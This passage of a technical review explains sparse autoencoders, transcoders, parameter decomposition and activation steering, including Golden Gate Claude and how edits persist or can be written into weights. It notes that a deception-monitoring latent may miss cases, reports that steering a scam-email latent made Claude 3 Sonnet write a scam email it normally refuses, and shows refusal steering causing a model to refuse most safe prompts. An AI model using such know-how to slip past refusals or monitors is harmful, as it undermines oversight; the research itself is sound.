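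Unused structure can also be a by-product of the model's own computation. Two neurons can compute the absolute value of a number x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Their activations are (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when it is negative, so an SAE will find two easily described latents, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. But the output weights add the two activations, so they use only the direction (1, 1), for which the SAE has no latent, and not (1, −1), which carries the sign of x.

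In a network this small, one can see the answer in the output weights. But a large MLP block might use 40,000 neurons to compute 80,000 functions, with each function spread over ten neurons that also help compute others. Nobody could pick out the relevant directions by eye in a block like that.

An SAE may thus also produce a latent for a concept that the model doesn't have. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives two hypothetical examples. A language model trained without Wikipedia probably has no direction for Wikipedia's citation style, but an SAE trained on the model's activations for Wikipedia articles might still find one. Similarly, an SAE trained on games of Civilization and Risk might find a latent for "strategic deception" when the model only has a broader feature for power dynamics. Monitoring for deception with this latent would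 miss cases outside those games that come from the broader feature.

Defenders of SAEs reply that a dictionary can be useful even if it divides concepts differently from the model. Someone with latents for "formal English" and "formal French" can study the effect of formality by combining them. This works if the latents are clear and together cover the concept. Critics answer that the individual neurons also contain all the information, and that a decomposition is meant to find the division that makes the model's computation simple.

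### How far causal tests reach

The most direct test is to change a latent during a forward pass and check whether the output changes as expected. For example, clamping the coding-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet made the model report errors in correct code. A result like this rules out the simplest objection, that later layers do not use the latent.

Passing a steering test doesn't establish that a latent is one of the model's own features. In the absolute-value network, raising the latent for positive numbers by 1 raises the output by 1. Raising the latent for negative numbers has the same effect, because both have the same output weight, so both pass the test. If a later layer reads a direction r of length one, steering by an amount s along a direction d changes what it reads by s(d·r). A made-up direction with a cosine of 0.6 to r therefore has 60% of the effect of r itself. This may partly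 explain why the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues could match trained ones at editing.

*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a harder test, in which researchers try to tell five real latents from five made-up ones with similar properties. They can use the model and individual prompts, but no dataset. This should be possible in toy models of superposition, where the weights are visibly adapted to the feature directions. It is not yet known whether it is possible for an SAE's latents in a language model.

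Causal tests also start from a latent that someone has already found, so they cannot reveal a step in the computation that has no latent in the dictionary.

### SAEs on untrained models

Another way to separate the data's contribution from the model's is to remove what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained model's vector for each token. A third used Pythia's published weights from before training.

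They also included a control that should be impossible to interpret. It kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, so "London" never entered the model as the same vector twice.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen latents, then used each description to judge whether the latent fires on marked tokens in other passages. Its accuracy was close to chance for the control, but for the randomised models it was much closer to the accuracy for the trained model, especially with the largest Pythia. In many settings, the SAEs also reconstructed the randomised models' activations about as well as the trained model's.

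An untrained transformer can produce such latents because it preserves much of the structure of its input. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Σ z_i d_i, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = Σ z_i (W d_i)

The directions change but the strengths z_i do not, so the result is as sparse as before. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random MLPs may even make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in the randomised Pythia models.

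Researchers disagree about how much the result counts against SAEs. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers as saying that the results are valid, but that the method for writing and scoring descriptions partly explains them. A latent that fires on a single token is very easy to describe, and a random model still has many such latents.

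Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this explanation. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not grow this way. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The gap was also larger in the smallest Pythia models.

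Heap and colleagues' results undermine the use of average description scores as evidence of learned computation. The results don't suggest that SAEs learn nothing about trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim this. For a single concept, one could run the same search on a randomised copy of the model. A latent for the token "London" would probably appear there as well. A latent for "London borough" that appeared only in the trained model would be better evidence that the model had learned to group the boroughs.

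### Training SAEs on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs bring the later layers into training. Braun and colleagues replaced an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and trained the SAE to minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σ f_i(x)

Here y is the model's original prediction, ŷ is its prediction with the reconstruction in place, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical.

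In the absolute-value network, such an SAE needs only one latent, in the direction (0.71, 0.71). It reconstructs (x, 0) poorly, as (x/2, x/2), but this gives exactly the right output. The latent's activity is also about 29% lower than that of the two ordinary latents, so it incurs a smaller penalty. Its direction matches the output weights, and the sign of the input is lost.

On GPT-2 Small, end-to-end SAEs raised the model's prediction loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did with the same number of active latents. The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs twice as much data or larger dictionaries did not noticeably narrow the gap.

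A reconstruction can also produce the right output through a different computation from the original model's, for example by exploiting a transformation in a later layer that the model normally uses for something else. With an end-to-end SAE, activations in later layers differed much more from the originals than with an ordinary SAE. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a version also trained to reproduce the activations of all later layers. At similar performance, it needed 37 active latents per token, somewhat more than the simpler end-to-end SAE but far fewer than an ordinary one. Activations in later layers stayed about as close to the originals as with the ordinary SAE.

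A wanted concept can still be missing. Rare concepts remain at a disadvantage, but a concept's chances now also depend on how much it affects the model's predictions rather than on its length in activation space. Concepts that strongly affect the next word are therefore more likely to appear in the dictionary than before. Concepts that the model represents but that seldom affect its output in ordinary text are less likely to appear, and these may be the ones an auditor is looking for.

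### Imitating a layer's computation

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Each transcoder latent describes a step of computation. Its encoder vector shows what the latent responds to in the MLP block's input, and its decoder direction shows what it adds to the output. A transcoder for the absolute-value network would have one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, both with the same decoder direction, which shows that the network discards the sign. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP blocks. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders are more interpretable than sparse autoencoders.

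Transcoders can still learn features of the data. If an MLP block only rotated its input, a transcoder trained on the pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) would learn one latent for each pair, even though the block applies the same rotation to every input.

Imitating a model's output well also doesn't guarantee imitating each block well. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced all four MLP blocks of a small language model with transcoders trained to preserve the model's output. In the best case, this raised the prediction loss by only 0.18 when each transcoder received the original model's activations, as it had in training. When transcoders trained this way received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with such errors did badly when the errors were absent. Bushnaq and colleagues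 conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for errors in the other layers. Training each transcoder separately made them more robust, but the loss still rose by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were in place.

Looking for a concept in a transcoder raises much the same problems as looking for one in an SAE, because a standard transcoder's loss also weighs accuracy against sparsity over ordinary text. Transcoders also show feature splitting. In one with about 4,000 latents, 57% of them had more than one match in a version with about 32,000. A transcoder may also have no latent for a concept that the residual stream merely carries past the MLP block, or for anything that happens in attention.

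### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts, rather than its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting the parameters into components that add up to the original network. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them on any input. Every component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same aims with smaller components. Bushnaq and colleagues developed it into VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which they applied to a complete language model.

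VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each part measures how far the input extends along V_c and outputs the vector U_c scaled by that amount. Δ is whatever remains, and training keeps it small. A separate network estimates, from 0 to 1, how necessary each part is on each token. Training then weakens or removes the unnecessary parts, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that changes the output most, and requires the output to stay nearly the same. Other loss terms keep the number of necessary parts low and discourage parts that serve several unrelated purposes.

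VPD tests many combinations of removals, which prevents it from creating a separate part for every text. Suppose a matrix passes x and y on unchanged, and again only (2, 1) and (1, 2) occur. The matrix can be split into two parts that write (2, 1) and (1, 2) and read along (0.67, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67), respectively. Each part contributes nothing on the other pair and can be removed there, so parameter decomposition may also reflect the pairs in the data. But if (1, 1) occurs too, it cannot get its own part, because that part would have to contribute nothing on the first two pairs, and no direction in two dimensions is at right angles to both. An SAE could add a latent for (1, 1).

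When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Only 2.7% of the parts in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest.

VPD also works on attention, where transcoders do not apply directly. In one layer, a part of the query weights and a part of the key weights together made several attention heads attend to the previous few tokens. Both parts were needed on over 96% of tokens. Removing the interaction between them destroyed this behaviour in all of those heads. Analysing one head at a time would not have shown that the heads share a mechanism.

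The model in these experiments had four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 Small. VPD needed an average of 205 parts per token, out of about 10,000 in use. The last column of the table gives the share of its original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What remains of the weights | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
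| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the necessary parts | 2.94 | 12% |

The parts that VPD marks as necessary therefore leave out much of what the model learned late in training. The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for harmful removals. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. Evidently, removing some of the parts marked as unnecessary together can greatly change the output.

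Runs with different seeds also don't produce the same parts. The average similarity between a part's read or write vector and its closest counterpart in another run was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for standard transcoders on single layers. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several decompositions may be equally faithful to the model. If so, there may be no single answer to which features a model has, even for someone who starts from the weights.

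VPD can also miss a wanted concept, for somewhat different reasons. Competition for space matters less than in an SAE, since about three quarters of the 38,912 available parts went unused. The parts must add up to nearly the original matrices, so they must include the weights that handle a rare concept, but those weights need not form a separate part. Few training examples would separate them, and the model may handle "London borough" through many general parts that it also uses for other places. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, so a concept stored there would not appear either.

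*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) offers a partial remedy with a method for finding only the parts of a model that process a chosen set of texts. This takes much less computing power than decomposing the whole model. Someone interested in London boroughs could supply texts about them to look for the weights involved. As with feature anchoring, this requires knowing the concept in advance and having examples of it. The parts found may instead be those for place names or British spelling.

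## What does editing a feature at inference change, and for how long?

Clamping a latent changes the model's activations but not its stored weights, so the effect depends on extra code that runs alongside the model. Parameter decomposition, by contrast, is a way to look for a concept in the weights themselves.

### One clamped forward pass

Suppose a researcher has an SAE for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and wants to hold latent i at the value c. For each token, the following happens:

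1. Layers 1 to 13 run as usual and produce the activation x.
2. The SAE's encoder computes f_i(x), the latent's current value.
3. The added code replaces x with x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i.
4. Layers 14 to 26 run as usual on x′, and the model computes its scores for the next token.

Templeton and colleagues describe the same edit differently. They split x into the SAE's reconstruction x̂ and the reconstruction error e, change one latent in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. The reconstruction contains the term f_i(x) d_i, so changing its strength to c gives

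x̂ + (c − f_i(x)) d_i + e = x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

An edit that left out the reconstruction error would change far more than one latent. In Claude 3 Sonnet, passing on only the reconstruction could remove up to about a third of the variance in the activations, even if the latent were set to the value it already had. Nobody could then tell which changes in the output came from editing the latent and which came from the missing variance.

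The worked example from the first section had x = (3, 2, 0.1), with latent 1 active at 2.8, latent 2 at 1.8 and the other two inactive. The reconstruction was (2.8, 1.8, 0), which left an error of (0.2, 0.2, 0.1).

| Edit | Added to x | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 2 clamped at 10 | 8.2 × (0, 1, 0) | (3, 10.2, 0.1) |
| Latent 2 clamped at 0 | −1.8 × (0, 1, 0) | (3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Latent 4 clamped at 5 | 5 × (0.6, 0, −0.8) | (6, 2, −3.9) |

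Clamping latent 2 to zero removes most, but not all, of the activation's component along that latent's direction. The component was 2 units long, but the latent's value was only 1.8. The remaining 0.2 is part of the reconstruction error, which the edit preserves. Clamping latent 4 also affects latent 1, because their directions overlap. Encoding the edited activation gives latent 1 a value of 5.8 instead of 2.8.

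Many studies steer by adding a fixed multiple of d_i to every token instead of clamping. The two methods differ when the latent is already active. With c = 10, a clamp raises a latent from 0 to 10 on one token but lowers it from 12 to 10 on another. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition to avoid such reversals. In *AxBench*, clamping steered worse than addition on average, although clamping improved markedly from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 9-billion-parameter one. Clamping only when the latent was below the target made no significant difference, so the reversals probably don't explain the gap.

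### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times the highest value it had reached on the SAE's training data. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet normally answers that it is an AI and has none. Anthropic reports that with the latent turned up, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.

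In May 2024 Anthropic let the public talk to this version for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model suggested spending ten dollars on the bridge's toll and, when asked for a love story, wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Anthropic had not added a system prompt or fine-tuned the model, so its stored parameters were unchanged.

Since the weights did not change, the edit could only use what training had already stored in them. Another latent in the same model fires on scam emails. Claude 3 Sonnet normally refuses to write a scam email, but it wrote one when researchers activated this latent strongly enough. The model already had the ability to write one, and Anthropic says the work added no capabilities.

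Templeton and colleagues found that most latents, like the bridge latent, had to be set far above their normal range before anything interesting happened. They suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, whereas in ordinary text several related latents are active together. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. A negative clamp subtracts a multiple of the latent's direction, which has no natural counterpart because the encoder never outputs a negative value.

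### How long the edit lasts

The added code changes only activations, so if the operator turns it off and starts a new conversation, the model behaves exactly as it did before the edit. If the same conversation continues, the edit leaves traces in two places.

The text a model writes while a feature is clamped can still affect its output after the clamp is off, because the model predicts each token from everything that precedes it. If it has already called itself a bridge, it may keep doing so for a while, just as it might if a user had typed those sentences into the prompt.

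The other is the cache. In every attention block, the model computes two vectors from each token's activation. The key helps determine how much attention later tokens pay to this one, and the value contains the information they receive from it. The software that runs the model usually stores both, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. In the layer after the edit, if one ignores the rescaling that most models apply first, the value vector of an edited token is

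W_V x′ = W_V x + (c − f_i(x)) W_V d_i

where W_V is a stored weight matrix. The second term stays in the cache after the code stops, and later tokens continue to receive it. The keys and values in all subsequent layers also come from edited activations. Clearing the cache and having the unedited model process the whole conversation again removes this trace, though the text remains.

If someone turns a clamp on halfway through a conversation, it affects only new tokens, because the earlier ones were cached without the edit. Templeton and colleagues applied their clamp at every token.

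Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how far the effect of a single edit extends in a task with a known answer. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit, 0 or 1, that depended on the order of the moves. At the token for this bit, they changed the activation in layer 12 to represent the opposite value but left the written token as it was.

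The model then computed the next state from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits of the same kind in random directions did this in about 2% of cases. The text had not changed, so the information must have reached the next state through the activations. In the first version, most of the information went through attention. Cutting one connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the place where the model predicts the next state, removed 94% of the effect.

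Shih and colleagues also let the model write the states itself. In the second version of the task, the model followed the edited value in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. By then, the text it had written also contained the altered states. These edits used directions computed from labelled examples instead of SAE latents, but clamping a latent can affect later output by the same two routes.

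### Advantages and costs

The advantage of a clamp over fine-tuning is that an operator can turn it on for one request and off for the next, or change its strength, while keeping a single copy of the weights in memory. An operator can also undo fine-tuning by reloading a saved copy of the original weights, although *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to adapt language models, classifies fine-tuning as hard to reverse and steering as easy.

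A clamp can also be conditional. For example, the code might turn up a refusal latent only when another latent indicates a harmful request. This spares ordinary requests the side effects, but the edit then depends on how well the other latent detects harmful requests. As earlier sections showed, a latent may not activate on many of the cases it seems to cover.

The extra code has to run on every token. For a ReLU latent, it uses only that latent's encoder vector and decoder direction, which takes about 4,600 multiplications per token in Gemma 2 2B. In a TopK SAE, whether a latent is active depends on all the others, so the code has to compute every latent's score. With 73,728 latents, this takes about 170 million multiplications, still less than a tenth of the roughly 2 billion the model itself performs. Training the SAE takes more resources than running this code. Ostermann and colleagues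 rate steering with learned dictionaries poorly on both compute and data, and prompting very well on both.

Someone who receives only the weights gets the original model. To apply the edit, they also need the latent's vectors, the value c and code that inserts the edit at the right layer. An edit that runs on another company's service lasts only as long as the service does. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* promoted such edits as an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning, but it now carries a notice from February 2026 that the company has deprecated its SAE interface and API. Some activation edits have an equivalent change to the weights, which avoids the dependence on separate code or an outside service.

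### What the edit leaves in place

Clamping a latent at zero may not remove the concept from the computation. Part of it may remain in the reconstruction error or in other latents, for example because of absorption. Later layers may also recompute the concept from related information. For example, if "London" is removed from a middle layer, later layers may recover it from "Thames" and "Westminster", which may still be represented there.

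Templeton and colleagues also believe that large models often spread a feature over several layers. An SAE on the residual stream can only capture what earlier layers have added. Suppose layers 1 to 13 contribute 6 units of a concept and layers 14 to 20 add another 4. Clamping the feature to zero after layer 13 removes the 6 units, but the later layers still add their 4 unless they depend on the first 6. This is one reason to distinguish suppressing a concept from unlearning it.

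Large edits cause a different problem by producing activations that the later layers did not encounter in training. In the worked example, clamping latent 2 at 10 increases the length of the activation from 3.6 to 10.6. Most transformers rescale the vector to a standard length at the start of each block. After rescaling, the first coordinate is 28% of the length instead of 83%, although the edit did not change it directly. A strong clamp therefore weakens everything else the activation represents.

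Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) examined this in image-generating models in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. When they used latents to remove an object such as a horse, the edited activations covered a wider range than the model's own. Strong edits caused severe visual artifacts, while weaker ones did not fully remove the object. They got cleaner images when they used the latents only to locate the object, then replaced the activations there with ones from other parts of the same image. The replacements stayed within the normal range because the model had computed them. Language models may respond differently, but they can repeat tokens when features are clamped to extreme values, which suggests a similar problem.

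### The right output by an unusual route

Steering a model to produce a desired output does not necessarily put it into the state it would normally be in when it produces that output. In the bit experiment, the edit came close to doing so, since the model applied its usual rule to the edited value. Shih and colleagues then tested whether the same is true of a common form of steering that uses averages of activations.

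They gave Qwen prompts with ten examples of changing present-tense verbs to the past tense, and gave Llama prompts with ten examples of translating English into Spanish. They then shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task. To restore the correct behaviour, they steered with a "function vector", the average output of selected attention heads on 45 prompts with the right answers.

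For comparison, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the matching correct prompt, in the chosen layer and every later layer. This made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They counted this gain as 100% and measured other edits against it.

| Edit to the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, in one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
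| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector scaled down to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The function vectors were much longer than the median distance between the activations for the shuffled and the correct prompt at that layer: 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They therefore produced much of the right behaviour without recreating the activation the model computes when it does the task normally.

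These ratios may partly reflect the choice of layer. If the model gathers most of the information about the task in later layers or at other tokens, the natural change at this point will be small and copying it will have little effect. Shih and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They tested only one task and one layer per model, and chose combinations in which steering worked well.

The direction of the vector also mattered less in Qwen than in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, achieved 61% to 67%, more than the intended vector did. A random direction achieved 18%. In Llama, none of the alternatives came close to the intended vector. The success of a large edit is therefore weak evidence that its direction represents the concept, unless other directions of the same length fail.

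The caution also applies to Golden Gate Claude, although function vectors are not SAE latents. Setting a latent to ten times its maximum activation gives it a value it never had on the SAE's training data. The model's replies show that the direction strongly promotes talk about the bridge, but not that the model normally uses the latent this way when it discusses the bridge.

### Side effects on general performance

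O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) show the drawbacks of a strong clamp most clearly in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for latents that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They picked the one that most consistently increased refusals of unsafe prompts and clamped it at an activation value of 10 or 12 (not 10 or 12 times its maximum). They also measured accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

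| Method | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt about safety | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Latent clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Latent clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

With the feature set to 12, the model refused nearly all unsafe prompts, but it also refused most safe ones, and its MMLU score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Refusals don't explain the lower scores on the two tests, because the model never refused a test question. Cassano and colleagues note that O'Brien and colleagues found similar damage whichever latents they manipulated. This suggests that much of the damage comes from disturbing the activations, not from anything specific to refusal.

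Weaker edits can do much less harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* reports that steering factors between −5 and 5 did not significantly affect accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions. This range was mostly the same for all 29 latents tested and similar on MMLU. If these factors are multiples of the latent's maximum, as in the work of Templeton and colleagues, then setting the bridge latent to ten times its maximum was well outside this range.

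A smaller intervention is not always safer, however. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) tested LlavaGuard, a model that judges whether images are safe, by clamping different numbers of latents on harmless inputs and measuring the effect with a classifier on the SAE's latents. With one latent clamped, the classifier assigned every harmless input to the "explicit" class. With four or eight clamped, it classified at least 99% correctly, but with sixteen it again got all of them wrong. In Qwen3.5-9B, clamping one, two or four latents made little difference, with 80% to 83% classified correctly. Finding the range that works therefore requires testing each model.

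Side effects also vary with context. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and compared how each one changed next-token scores across contexts. A cosine of 1 with the average change would mean the latent always pushed the scores in the same direction. In follow-up tests on selected latents, the average cosine was 0.54 to 0.61 in GPT-2 Small and 0.80 to 0.88 in Pythia-70M, but only about 0.2 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of these tests used one fixed strength, so stronger edits may behave differently.

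Some of this disturbance is predictable before steering. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose decoder directions lay close to those of other latents tended to disturb more latents in a later layer. Latent 4 had this effect on latent 1 in the worked example. In Llama 3.1 8B, a predictor based on several such properties identified latents that caused about a quarter less disturbance, relative to their effect on the output, than those it ranked worst. It did not find latents with significantly more consistent effects.

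Changing the weights also has side effects. *CorrSteer* (2025) compared steering with fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B as ways to get more test questions right. On MMLU, one version of its steering method corrected 697 answers and spoiled 182, while fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and spoiled 1,108. The net gains were almost equal, at 515 and 508, but steering spoiled far fewer answers. On the harder MMLU-Pro, steering corrected 51 answers and spoiled 40, while fine-tuning corrected 418 and spoiled 357. Fine-tuning had the larger net gain, 61 against 11, and the share of changed answers that got worse was nearly the same for both.

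## When can an edit to activations be written into the weights?

Some activation edits have an exact equivalent in the weights, so someone who downloads the edited weights needs no extra code. A layer's matrix M and bias b (a stored constant vector) can compute any affine function, meaning one of the form Mx + b. An edit of that form can therefore be built into M and b, but an edit that acts only when some condition holds, such as a clamp, cannot.

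### Adding a constant vector

The simplest kind of steering adds the same vector s·d to the activation on every token. Suppose this happens after layer 13, and that the MLP block in layer 13 ends by computing Wz + b, where z holds the values of its neurons. The block adds this result to the residual stream r, so

r + (Wz + b) + s·d = r + Wz + (b + s·d)

Replacing b with b + s·d therefore gives the same activation as the steering code on every input.

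Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) write in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". They are right about the existing matrices, which are the weights they mean. A matrix's output doubles when its input doubles, but the offset should stay the same. Suppose a single neuron takes the values 1 and 2 equally often, and we want a shift of 1 in both cases. Changing the neuron's output weight by m gives shifts of m and 2m. The squared error is smallest when m = 0.6, which gives shifts of 0.6 and 1.2 instead of 1.

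This matters in practice because some models have no bias to change. In Gemma 3, for example, each MLP block ends in a matrix with no bias. Adding one would require the software that runs the model to support the changed architecture. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) instead changed Gemma 3's existing matrices to reproduce the shift as closely as they could.

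One existing matrix, the table of token vectors, can hold a constant exactly. Adding s·d to each vector in the table adds it to every token. But s·d then enters the model before layer 1, so it also affects layers 1 to 13.

Unlike steering code, which an operator can turn on for some requests only, a stored bias acts on every token of every text.

### Removing or scaling a direction

Let d be a direction of length one for formal tone. Removing it from an activation means subtracting the activation's component along d:

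x′ = x − d(d·x) = (I − ddᵀ)x

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and ddᵀ keeps only the part of a vector along d. If x = Wz, then x′ = (I − ddᵀ)Wz, so replacing W with (I − ddᵀ)W has the same effect as removing d from the output.

Take d = (0.6, 0.8), a matrix W that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and the input (1, 1). The output is (2, 1). Its component along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so removing it leaves

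(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The edited matrix is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1.28 | −0.48 |
| Row 2 | −0.96 | 0.36 |

Applied to (1, 1), it also gives (0.8, −0.6).

The residual stream is the sum of the token's stored vector and the output of each block, so removing d from the stream requires removing it from every term. Glass and colleagues therefore edit the table of token vectors and the last matrix of every attention and MLP block. Whatever an unedited matrix writes along d stays in the stream. Any biases added to the stream need the same edit.

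Editing all of these matrices corresponds to steering code that removes d after every block, not to removing d once after layer 13, which still lets layers 1 to 13 use formal tone in their own computations. The single removal is harder to write into the weights because the residual stream carries each vector from one layer to the next by addition, and, as Zhu and Khalili (2026) point out in *WAQS*, this path has no matrix that could absorb the change. Replacing W with W(I − ddᵀ) in every later matrix that reads the stream is not equivalent, because the edited matrices would also discard anything that later blocks write along d, which a single removal leaves in place. The vector's scale would also differ, because the model rescales it before these matrices read it, by an amount that depends on its whole length, including the part along d.

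Gemma 3 also rescales each MLP block's output before adding it to the stream, so removing d from the block's last matrix doesn't remove exactly d from what reaches the stream. One can correct the direction for the model's stored scaling factors, but the rescaling also makes the rest of the block's output slightly larger than before the edit.

The same formula can weaken or strengthen a direction:

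W′ = W ± a·ddᵀW

In the example, weakening with a = 0.5 gives (1.4, 0.2), and strengthening with a = 0.5 gives (2.6, 1.8). Strengthening multiplies the output's existing component along d, so an output with no such component doesn't change. If a model represents informal text as a negative amount of formal tone, strengthening makes informal text more informal, which adding a constant vector would not do.

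Glass and colleagues used this edit to shorten replies in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the difference in mean activations between prompts that ask for a brief summary and prompts that invite a long answer, and strengthened this direction by a different amount in each layer. The average reply fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. All the test prompts asked for a very brief summary, so the models probably already represented brevity on them, and the edit could amplify it. In preliminary tests, using a = 1 in every layer produced degenerate text.

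### Clamping a latent

Clamping latent i at the value c adds (c − f_i(x)) d_i to the activation. Written out, this is

c·d_i − d_i ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

The first term is a constant, which can be stored as a bias. The second can be computed by a single neuron that applies the weights w_i and the offset b_i to x, then a ReLU, and adds the result to the stream along −d_i. Adding one neuron and a bias to the network therefore reproduces a clamp on a ReLU latent exactly, as part of the stored model.

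The neuron needs a small block of its own between layers 13 and 14. The MLP block in layer 13 reads the stream before adding its own output, so a neuron there would receive the wrong x. A neuron in layer 14's MLP block would come too late, because the attention block in layer 14 would already have used the unedited activation. In Gemma 2 2B, the new block would hold 6,913 numbers: 2,304 each for w_i, −d_i and c·d_i, and one for the offset. The steering code needs nearly the same numbers, so the main gain is that they come in the same file as the model. The software still needs code to run the extra block. For a TopK latent, whose activity depends on all the others, the block would have to contain the whole encoder.

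Without growing the network, an exact version is generally impossible. Zhu and Khalili state the condition: a linear layer can absorb an edit precisely when the edit is affine. A clamp is not, as latent 2 of the worked example from the first section shows. Its direction is (0, 1, 0) and its offset −0.2, so clamping it at 10 changes only the second coordinate:

| Second coordinate before the clamp | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
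|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the clamp | 9 | 10 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The result rises in step with the input up to 0.2 and stays constant above that, so a single matrix and bias cannot produce it.

A bias alone can still approximate a strong clamp. Golden Gate Claude's latent was clamped at 10M, where M is the highest value it reached on the SAE's training data. The clamp adds 10M along the latent's direction on tokens where the latent would normally be zero, and 9M where it would be at its maximum. A bias that always adds 10M would therefore differ from the clamp by at most about a tenth, as long as the latent would otherwise stay between 0 and M.

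Clamping a latent at zero is harder to imitate in the weights. In the worked example, clamping latent 4 at zero leaves the activation (3, 2, 0.1) unchanged, because the latent is already zero there. Removing the latent's direction with a projection would subtract its whole score of 1.72 along that direction, changing the activation to about (1.97, 2, 1.48). Clamping leaves unrelated text alone because the latent's offset keeps it at zero there, and a projection has no offset.

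### Affine edits that adapt to the input

An edit does not have to add the same vector everywhere in order to be storable. Zhu and Khalili use a quadratic probe, which scores a concept with

q(x) = xᵀPx + p·x + b

where P is a symmetric matrix, p a vector and b a number, all learned from labelled examples. To steer, they move the activation in the direction in which the score rises fastest, which is 2Px + p. With strength α, this gives

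x′ = (I + 2αP)x + αp

This edit is affine, so if a layer computes x = Wz + b₀, we can write the edit into the weights by replacing W with (I + 2αP)W and b₀ with (I + 2αP)b₀ + αp. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth scores, only those of degree two or lower give an affine edit in this way.

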